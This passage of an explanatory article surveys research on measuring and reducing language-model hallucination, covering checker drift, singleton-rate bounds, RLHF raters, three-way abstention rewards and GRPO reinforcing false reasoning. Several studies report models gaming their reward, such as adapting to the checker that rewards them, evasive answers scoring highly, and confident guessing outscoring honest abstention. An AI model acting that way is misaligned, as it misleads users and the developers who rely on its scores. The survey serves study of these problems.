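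Their tests cover knowledge, maths and code, so the figures may not apply to hallucination rates, which can also oscillate during pretraining. If the true hallucination rate varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.4 points before any sampling error. A 2-point improvement would then be hard to confirm even with a perfect checker and unlimited prompts. Averaging five neighbouring checkpoints at each end would reduce the 1.4 points to about 0.6, if their fluctuations were independent.

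### False progress from a drifting checker

So far the checker's error rates have stayed fixed. Training changes how a model writes, however, and a checker may find errors harder to spot in one style than in another. Suppose the true rate stays at 20%, but the new checkpoint phrases its false claims in a way that lowers the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.7. The measured rates are

before: 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%

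after: 0.7 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 22%

The measured rate has fallen by 2 points, although the model hallucinates as much as before. A developer who assumed fixed error rates would conclude that the true rate had dropped to about 17%. Using more prompts doesn't correct this mistake and makes it more convincing. With 4,800 prompts per checkpoint, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the false improvement is about four standard errors and looks clearly real.

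Changes in the false-alarm rate distort the measured rate even more, because most claims are true. When h is 20%, a given change in f moves the measured rate four times as much as the same change in s. If f fell from 10% to 7.5%, perhaps because the model had started writing true claims in words closer to Wikipedia's, the measured rate would also drop from 24% to 22%. Drift can also hide progress. If the true rate fell from 20% to 18% while f rose from 10% to 12%, the measured rate would rise slightly, to 24.2%. To detect drift, the developer has to estimate s and f again for each checkpoint, for example by having people check a small sample of its answers.

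Checkers differ in how they score evasive answers. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) reports on a system in which several models revise an answer in turn. The original evaluator measured a gain of 0.378 in one of the scores, while Gemma 4 measured 0.274 and Qwen 3 measured 0.200. Of the judges compared with human labels, the original evaluator agreed with the labels least. It gave an average of 0.740 to answers that discussed a question's topic but said nothing about the invented thing the question asked about. Two stronger judges gave such answers 0.179 and 0.074. Training that made a model more evasive would therefore score as a large improvement with the original evaluator and a small one, at best, with the stronger judges.

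Abstention can cause similar disagreement. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Gemma models tended not to answer. A metric based on similarity to a reference text gave them low scores for this, while GPT-4 and a trained classifier scored them higher. Some of the metrics also showed opposite trends on the same questions as model size increased.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how far differences in error rates can distort a comparison. Fiedler used exam questions with known answers, so the models' true accuracies were known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judge models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with error bars that ruled out a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers, with s − f at 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. On maths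 questions, where the error rates looked much more alike, the models were nearly tied, but the judges still put Gemma about 4 points behind. Checkpoints from one run probably differ less than these two unrelated models, but the improvements that developers look for between checkpoints are also smaller.

A checker's error rate can drift even when the model being checked stays the same. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge with web search to decide whether the citations in models' answers existed. During data collection the judge's searches became less reliable, and it flagged more real works as fabricated. One comparison tested whether asking for citations led to more fabrication than asking for an answer of similar length. The difference was 12.6 points with the original procedure and 28.4 points with the corrected one. Such drift mostly weakens a comparison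 if it affects both sides equally, but it can create or reverse a difference if it affects one side more. Naboulsi had planned a test for this unequal drift. A developer who checks the first checkpoint in March and the last in June runs the same risk, and can reduce it by rechecking both sets of answers at the same time.

### A training run with two verdicts

In one set of reinforcement learning runs, changing how the checkers read the model's output reversed a conclusion about the training. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a model to look at a chest X-ray and fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings. A second model, the training checker, read the checklist without seeing the image and decided whether it supported a sentence from a medical report. The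 trained model earned a reward when that decision matched the label. Afterwards, MedGemma, a medical model not used in the training, judged the same sentences from the same checklists. The researchers measured success as the share of false sentences rejected minus the share of true sentences rejected, which is again s − f.

The checklists often left findings out. During training, software had put the findings in a fixed order and entered each missing one as absent before the checker read the list. Vosoughi and colleagues evaluated the saved checklists both as the model wrote them and in this training format. These are the gains from training, averaged over three runs:

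| How the checkers read the checklist | Gain, training checker | Gain, independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 3.8 points | 7.0 points |
| In the training format | 6.0 points | 3.1 points |

Both rows describe the same checklists from the same runs. The first row suggests that the model got better at describing X-rays, because a checker not used in training measured the larger gain. The second row suggests that the model partly adapted to the checker that rewarded it, because that checker measured about twice the gain that the independent one did.

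The likely reason is that checkers treat missing entries differently. When a checklist did not mention a finding and the report correctly ruled it out, the training checker accepted the report's sentence 64% of the time and MedGemma 79%. Across eight checking models, the rate ranged from 1% to 97%. Training also changed how much the model left out. It listed an average of 10.4 findings before training, and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 after the three runs. The checkers' error rates therefore depended on something that training had changed, as in the example of false progress.

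All four gains are positive, so the format did not make an improvement look like a decline. Neither checker's shift is statistically clear, but the difference between the two shifts is clearer, at 6.2 points with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 10.5. Vosoughi and colleagues planned that comparison before reading the checklists, and found a similar difference of 7.7 points on patients held out from training.

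## Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning: what the loss leaves unmeasured

The loss in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning measures only how well a model predicts existing text. A model can predict that text as well as its information allows and still write falsehoods when generating its own text.

Suppose a sentence gives the birthday of a person who appears nowhere in the model's training text. The best prediction gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, on the date. If the model writes such a sentence itself, it picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that wrote "on an unknown date" would avoid the falsehood but have a higher loss, because the real text has a date there.

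Because the loss is averaged over all words, a drop in it also doesn't show whether the model has learned facts or phrasing. If the sentence has 20 words and the date counts as one of them, learning the date perfectly lowers the average loss by about 0.3. Lowering the loss on each of the other 19 words by 0.31 has the same effect.

### Recognising valid text and writing it

OpenAI points out that a model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know" or only copies passages from error-free training text. Pretraining does not produce such models because they predict new text badly. To show what a model that predicts well must do, Kalai and colleagues connect writing valid text to the easier task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

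They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of ones that contain an error. The test for the easier task is an even mix of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training data, and errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

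error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source of its training data assign to the texts above the threshold. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's implied confidence and how often it is right.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first is a false text that the model labels valid. Each such text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must give it a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the misclassification rate. The second is a valid text below the threshold. The model gives each of these a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|. But if δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability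 below the threshold as the source does, and the rest of that probability has to fall on false texts.

For a small example, take a source that only states birthdays and is equally likely to mention any of 1,000 people. There are 1,000 true sentences and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and, for the other 200 people, spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each true sentence it has learned gets a probability of 1/1,000 and passes the threshold of 1/364,000. Each sentence about the other 200 people gets 1/365,000 and just fails. The model's only mistakes on the test are the 200 true birthdays it rejects, which are a fifth of the valid half, so its misclassification rate is 10%. Model and source both give 80% of their probability to the sentences above the threshold, so δ is 0. The error rate in writing must be at least

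2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%

and it is in fact 19.9%, since the model guesses a birthday 20% of the time and almost always guesses wrong.

If the model instead wrote "I don't know this person's birthday" for those 200 people, it would make no errors. It would then put all its probability above the threshold, where the source puts only 80%, so δ would be 20 percentage points and the bound would drop to about zero. Pretraining discourages this solution. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together, so while δ is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss. OpenAI's preprint also reproduces charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

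### Facts that appear once

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues call a fact a singleton if it appears only once in the training data, and define the singleton rate as the share of training examples that are singletons. Suppose a training set mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

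The share of birthday mentions in the training data that are the only one for that person is roughly the chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to somebody new, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The errors come from these unseen people. A model could memorise the birthdays mentioned only once and get them right, but their share of the data indicates how many others are missing. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers the data do not contain. The unseen birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, so the model can do no better than chance on them.

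For N training examples, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise this bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The 20% figure is an approximation for very large N. With δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. The bound cannot be much higher, because they also describe a calibrated procedure with an error rate close to the singleton rate. The procedure memorises every answer in the data and guesses the rest, abstaining as often as the source does.

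A developer could in principle use the singleton rate to estimate a minimum hallucination rate without checking any facts. The theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, but to calculate the singleton rate for real text, the developer would have to recognise the same fact in different wordings across a huge collection.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the singleton rate. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They had the complete list of true records, so they could count every false one the models produced. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination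 rate to stay far below the singleton rate. The exact relationship varied with the model and the data, and Miao and Kearns treat the theory as a guide to the direction of change, not as a formula for predicting rates.

### How far the bound reaches

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in the data. Both assumptions are false in practice, but relaxing them should make errors more common, so they do not weaken the lower bound. A more important limitation is that the bound covers only some kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models often invent references to books and articles, although publications tend to appear many times, in catalogues, CVs and other people's bibliographies. They suggest that the model stores such facts poorly. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes a family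 of theories built on a similar idea, that a model compresses its training data and loses details in the process. A low singleton rate therefore does not guarantee that a model rarely hallucinates.

A model can also avoid the bound through δ. OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Its preprint describes a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. A more general model can lose many correct answers by abstaining. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting its hallucination rate to 5% by abstaining on the least certain questions also discards 52% of its correct answers.

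Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, revisit Kalai and Vempala's (2024) earlier version of the theory and prove that a model which produces statements absent from its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The proof relies on the assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for statements that follow from known ones. For example, a model that has learned somebody's dates of birth and death can correctly give their age at death even if no text mentions it.

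Xu and colleagues (2024) used computability theory to prove that any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts that result but shows why it matters little in practice. An infinite set of inputs can still be very improbable. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anybody asks one. The paper proves that enough good training data, with a suitable algorithm, can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. This is compatible with the singleton bound, because with enough data nearly every fact that people ask about would appear more than once. Neither result gives a way to tell how close a real training set comes to that point.

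### Learning to detect falsehood from true text

Even if all pretraining text were true, it would contain no examples marked as false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program could learn from such text to tell whether a language model hallucinates.

In this setting, a world is a set of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds but isn't told which one is real. It receives the real world's statements one at a time, with each one eventually appearing, and it can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

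Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists only when the true statements are enough to identify which possible world is real. Learning theorists have studied this identification problem since the 1960s, and it is unsolvable for most collections of possible worlds.

An example with numbered statements shows the difficulty. In one possible world every statement is true, and for each number n there is another world in which only the first n are true. The language model under test produces all the statements. Suppose the detector receives statement 1 over and over. It must eventually output "hallucinates", because the model does hallucinate in the world where only statement 1 is true. Statement 2 then repeats until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, then statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so the sequence fits the world where all of them are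 true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector wrongly outputs "hallucinates" infinitely often.

Some collections are easier, such as one in which each world consists of the multiples of a single number. The smallest number seen so far will eventually be that number, which identifies the world. Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an impossible case, apparently by mistake, but their theorem does not depend on it.

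Labelled falsehoods make detection possible. If the detector receives every possible statement with a correct true or false label, it can succeed for any collection of worlds that can be written as a list. Whenever a statement labelled false arrives, the detector looks up whether the model would produce it, and answers "hallucinates" if it would. This works because every falsehood eventually arrives with a label. Unlike a checker used during training, the detector never has to judge an unlabelled statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and whether it could cope with wrong labels.

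The impossibility result does not rule out fact-checkers like SAFE, which look up outside evidence on individual claims. It also concerns eventual certainty about everything a model might produce, whereas training only requires tolerable detection and false-alarm rates on the answers the model actually writes. Karbasi and colleagues read the second theorem as support for training with human feedback. The theorem does support collecting examples of false statements, but people can label only a tiny fraction of them, and the theorem gives no guarantee when the labels are incomplete.

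### Testing a model before it follows instructions

Developers who want to track hallucination during pretraining have to test a base model, one that has only been pretrained. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "Where was Marie Curie born?", it may write "Warsaw", but it may also add four answer options or the next question of a quiz. A missing answer may therefore be due to the format rather than a gap in what the model has learned. The preceding text also affects whether a false statement is a hallucination, since a model that continues a short story is supposed to make things up.

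One remedy is to fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint on questions and answers before testing it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, rejected this because it takes too much compute to repeat throughout training. The extra training also changes the model being measured.

*Hallucination Detox* (Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 16 base models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints each. Scores on its hallucination measures went up and down throughout training, even as the training loss settled. On question answering, the best scores came from earlier checkpoints. The paper concludes that a settled loss is a poor guide to when to stop training.

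That conclusion is plausible, but the measures behind it only partly concern false statements. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers to the same prompt and scores how much they contradict one another, so a model that repeats the same falsehood every time does well. Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference, which is a particular problem with base models. Perplexity, a function of the loss, measures how well the model predicts text. Model size made almost no difference to the SelfCheckGPT scores, although a model with 12 billion parameters almost certainly gets more facts right than one with 70 million, so the scores are probably not tracking factual errors. Some of the oscillation may also be sampling error.

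Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also propose a training method, Sensitivity Dropout, which switches off the parts of the model's internal representation that fluctuate most between checkpoints. They report that it improves reliability at test time by up to 17%. The method relies on a quick estimate of how much a model's answers vary, so, like SelfCheckGPT, it misses falsehoods that the model repeats consistently.

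Zucchet and colleagues used invented facts to measure what a model had learned without question answering. They trained small models on biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. Every sentence names the person and the type of fact before the fact itself, so the loss on the words stating the fact measures whether the model has learned it. The test biographies used sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not do well just by memorising sentences.

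They compared this loss with that of an ideal model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. With 100 equally common birthplaces, the ideal loss is ln 100, or about 4.6. For people absent from the training data, no model can do better than this on average, and a higher loss means the model is too confident. If it puts 90% probability on one birthplace and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 6.8.

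The models first learned the general frequencies, then stayed near the ideal loss for a while, and finally began to learn facts about individuals. When they began learning these facts, their loss on unseen people rose above the ideal. They had become overconfident about people they had no information on, though they were still less confident about them than about people in the training data.

In the birthplace example, the ideal model and the overconfident one are both wrong 99% of the time about an unseen person, because neither has any information, so a count of false statements would be the same for both. But the overconfident model's guesses look more like knowledge, which makes them harder to detect from its uncertainty. Zucchet and colleagues could measure this with the ordinary loss because they knew which words carried facts and which people were missing from the data, but nobody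 has that information for the text used to train a commercial model.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

An example answer used in supervised fine-tuning may be entirely true and still contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on such examples can increase hallucination. According to OpenAI's summary of their work, the hallucination rate may fall at first and rise later. A developer who tested only an early checkpoint could conclude that the new examples were helping.

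One possible reason is that the examples teach the model to state things it has no basis for. Another is that fine-tuning damages what the model had already learned, which Zucchet and colleagues observed directly. When they fine-tuned their models on new fictional people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this damage.

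The models' attention patterns, which control how they combine information from different words, stayed stable throughout. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the damage mainly to the layers that store associations between names and facts, and they reproduced the effect in a tiny network without attention. Their main models had only 44 million parameters outside the word embeddings and trained only on biographies, so the damage may be smaller in a large model with more varied data.

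Miao and Kearns varied how often facts appeared during fine-tuning. When the training data was biographies, fewer singletons led to less hallucination. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tested. They attribute this to the calibration term in the bound, because repetition makes the model overconfident about facts it has learned well and so leaves less probability for invented ones. This is evidence against the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. Kalai and Vempala, who have a stake in the theory, reviewed the paper, which is the theory's main test.

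To keep unfamiliar facts out of fine-tuning, a developer has to find out which facts are new to the model. A fact-checker can't identify them, because the facts are true. The usual method is to turn each fact into a question, ask the model several times before fine-tuning, and compare its replies with the example answer. With 10,000 examples, five facts in each and ten attempts per fact, the model has to write 500,000 short replies. Each comparison is simple, though, because the example supplies the correct answer and nobody has to search for evidence. Chen and colleagues probably avoided much of the problem by having the model write its own candidate answers, since it then mostly trains on facts it can already produce.

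The result still depends on how the developer asks and grades the questions. *HACK* (2025), a study of how hallucination relates to a model's knowledge and certainty, classified facts as known or unknown by exact match with a reference answer. A check of 40 classifications found one error, but with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 13%. Models can also hold a fact internally but consistently fail to state it. A question test would label that fact new, and a developer who removed it from the training data would lose an example that might have taught the model to state it.

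## Rewards that cannot see the false statement

Reinforcement learning can make false answers rarer, but only if the reward drops when an answer is false. Several common rewards don't penalize some or all false statements, so training reinforces convincing false statements as if they were true.

### Raters who cannot check

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters first read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Raters can see at once whether a biography is clear and complete, but checking one date in it may take minutes of searching.

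Suppose a model's answer to a hard question is right 40% of the time, and raters notice one wrong answer in five. If they prefer a confident answer to "I'm not sure" unless they have noticed an error, the confident answer wins

40% + 60% × 80% = 88%

of the comparisons. If they noticed every error, it would win only 40%. The reward model learns from the 88%, so it gives confident answers to such questions high scores even though most of them are false.

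In a 2023 talk summarised by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said he thought reinforcement learning could teach a model when to admit uncertainty, because models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. But RLHF rewarded only human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and raters sometimes lacked the information to verify a claim. Rankings also don't record how much better one answer is, so a rater who prefers an answer because it has one fewer false date gives it the same label as a rater who prefers its layout. Long answers made the problem harder, since they usually mix true and false statements, and the only fault might be one error in 100 lines of code.

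In another talk that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. For factual claims, the rater's judgement stands in for the truth, and the reward model's prediction stands in for the rater's judgement.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that refuse, admit uncertainty or give little information, so reward models learn to prefer confident assertion. This incentive is plausible, but in the results of *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), RLHF did not consistently raise or lower hallucination. The paper included RLHF among its comparison methods for two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over four question sets, RLHF raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 1.1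 percentage points for Qwen and 4.7 for Llama when the models had no retrieved documents, and lowered it by 0.9 and 4.5 points when they did. RLHF did not always reduce abstention either. Without documents, Llama abstained on 21.5% of questions after RLHF, up from 14.8%, and answered fewer correctly. Both models had already gone through their developers' post-training, so these figures show only the effect of a further round of RLHF.

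### The price of a wrong guess

When a question has a known answer, a program can grade the reply and developers don't need raters. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected reward for answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c

and its reward for abstaining is 0. Answering therefore pays whenever c is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected reward of 1/365, which is more than nothing. OpenAI makes the same point about public leaderboards, where a model that guesses will outscore a more careful one over thousands of questions.

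A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer earns −λ, the expected reward for answering is c − λ(1 − c), which is positive only when

c > λ/(1 + λ)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the developer can set this threshold to a chosen confidence t by setting the penalty λ to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. With a penalty of 3, answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so it should answer. In a December 2025 talk, Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, proposed this kind of scoring, with the penalty based on the confidence a particular use requires.

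The grader doesn't need the model's confidence, only to label each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. But grading errors matter more when the threshold is high. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the grader marks one in ten right answers as wrong, perhaps because of unexpected wording. A right answer then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, so a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it.

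### Three-way rewards in training

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits Godin and colleagues with proposing, in 2019, a reward with separate values for right answers, abstentions and errors. TruthRL uses such a reward with GRPO, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

Because GRPO compares answers within a group, the effect of a reward depends on the other answers in the group. For example, eight rollouts for one question might include two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. With the two-way reward (1 for right, 0 otherwise), the average is 0.25. Right answers get an advantage of +0.75, while wrong answers and abstentions both get −0.25, so training discourages abstaining as much as being wrong. With the three-way reward (1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong), the average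 is −0.25, and the advantages are +1.25 for right answers, +0.25 for abstentions and −0.75 for wrong answers. With these values, training reinforces abstention whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, which fits a threshold of 50%.

If no rollout is right, the two-way reward is 0 for all of them, and the group provides no training signal. The two-way reward can therefore discourage abstaining but never encourage it, and Wei and colleagues saw the abstention rate drop quickly to almost zero.

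They tested both rewards on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B got 48.8% of the questions right and 43.5% wrong. After training, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong with the two-way reward, and 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong with the three-way reward. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by under 4 points and errors by 20 points. The share of errors among attempted answers fell from 47% before training to 26% with the three-way reward. Abstaining at random would have left that share unchanged, so the model was choosing sensibly when to abstain. Without documents, averaged over four question sets, the two-way reward raised Llama's errors from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the three-way reward cut them to 20.5% and hardly changed accuracy.

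Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a larger cost. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Two-way reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

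With the three-way reward, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83.0% of these questions, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Gao and colleagues call this an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, and these groups reinforce abstention. If all rollouts eventually abstain, they earn the same reward and learning stops. The details of the set-up matter, because a Qwen2.5 7B that Wei and colleagues trained with the same reward abstained on only about half of its NaturalQuestions test questions.

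KARL uses the group of rollouts to estimate whether the model knows the answer. If at least one rollout is right, right answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. In the first phase, part of the data uses the two-way reward instead, so that the model learns what it can answer before it learns to abstain.

This rule counts one lucky guess as knowledge. A model with a one-in-eight chance of being right will produce at least one right answer in about two thirds of groups of eight, and in those groups the rule scores an abstention the same as an error. That may partly explain why training with KARL leads to more errors than training with the plain three-way reward. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

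*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives abstention the most generous reward: 1 for a right answer or an abstention, and 0 for an error. Answering can never earn more than abstaining, so the threshold is effectively 100%, and a policy trained only on this reward could abstain on everything. In practice, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers many little-known subjects, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper's explanation is that training changes the model as little as possible, and keeping its confident right answers requires no change. If so, the abstention rate depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point rather than on a threshold the developer chose.

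Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the threshold formula more directly. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on school maths problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining had the same average reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. After training with a quarter of this break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1% of new problems in one run and 3% in another. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs.

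By the formula, a penalty that high should make the model abstain only on problems it has less than about a 90% chance of getting right. Instead, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The penalty changed the model's behaviour on almost all problems together rather than problem by problem, so the formula gives the best behaviour under a reward, but training may not find it. In a run with 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because training raised its accuracy above the 75% that this penalty requires.

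Bottman and Oblomkov also summarise earlier work in which training on maths problems made models less likely to refuse unanswerable ones. Adding unanswerable problems to the training, and rewarding refusal only on those, restored the refusals. The mix of training questions therefore matters as well as the reward, since training only on answerable questions does little to teach a model to abstain.

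### From short answers to long ones

These results come mostly from questions with a short known answer. Abstaining loses more when the answer is long, because the model withholds many facts instead of one. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. On average 19 of the claims are true, but the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. A reward that counts the biography as wrong if it contains any error, and favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, would therefore favour abstaining.

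Scoring each claim separately would fix this part of the problem. If a true claim scores 1, a false one −t/(1 − t) and an omitted one 0, a model maximizes its expected score by including exactly those claims whose chance of being true is above t. But the grader would then have to judge every claim, and no answer key can cover them all. Adding up the scores would also encourage padding, because every trivial true statement earns another point.

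*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) provides some evidence that all-or-nothing rewards transfer badly to long answers. It combines rewards for factual grounding with rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should cover. On checklist and creative-writing prompts unlike the training data, making grounding an all-or-nothing condition worked less well than using the rubric alone or a softer combination of the two. Grounding was still useful in general. The gains from three-way rewards on short questions are therefore a reason to try penalising false claims in long answers, but they don't show how much this would help.

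### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Even when a question has a known answer, the reward usually depends only on the model's final answer. Reasoning models, which some studies have found to hallucinate more than others, write long passages of reasoning before they answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers "Mount Everest", but its reasoning places the mountain in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres. The model retracts both statements before answering. Because the final answer is right, training makes the whole rollout more probable, including the false statements.

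Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models remember such statements. They used GRPO to train six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two question sets, TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about particular stories and articles. The models read those stories and articles in an extra round of pretraining. Each set had 3,609 training questions, and the models wrote eight rollouts per question.

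From rollouts with a right final answer, GPT-4.1-mini picked out a false statement, checking it against the original story or the web. It then turned the statement into a multiple-choice question. For the Everest example, the question would be "Where is Mount Everest located?", with Arizona as one option and three other plausible places. The researchers put these questions to eight checkpoints saved during training and to the starting model. Their memorisation score is

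average recall at later checkpoints − recall at the last checkpoint before the model wrote the statement

where recall is the share of questions on which the model chooses its own false statement.

Recall of rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. Recall of false statements collected in the same way from 1,000 questions outside the training data rose by only 0.17 points. The rise for rewarded statements appeared in all six models on both question sets and ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 points.

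A second comparison helps to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of writing the statement. When a false statement came from a rollout with a wrong final answer, which training discourages, the average score was about −1 point. Rewarding a right answer therefore seems to teach the false statements that come with it, and penalising a wrong answer seems to slightly weaken the false statements in that rollout.

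Retracting a statement made no measurable difference to its score. On TriviaQA, retracted and unretracted statements scored within 0.18 points of each other for every model. A manual check found 87% to 91% of the retraction labels correct, so labeling errors could not have hidden a large difference. Retracting a mistaken step is useful in mathematics because only the final result matters, but here the false statement stays in the text that training reinforces.

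Harder questions produced more memorisation. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this happens because standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight rollouts, a right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only one and about 0.4 if seven are right. A false statement in the only right answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced much more strongly, and a model is also likely to know least about hard questions.

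After training with the reward, the models were also less likely to reject all the options. When "None of the above" replaced one of the options, they chose it 7.23 points less often. For statements from questions outside the training data, there was almost no change. The memorised statements mostly remained after another round of training. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the score by only 0.52 points. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, gave similar results to GRPO.

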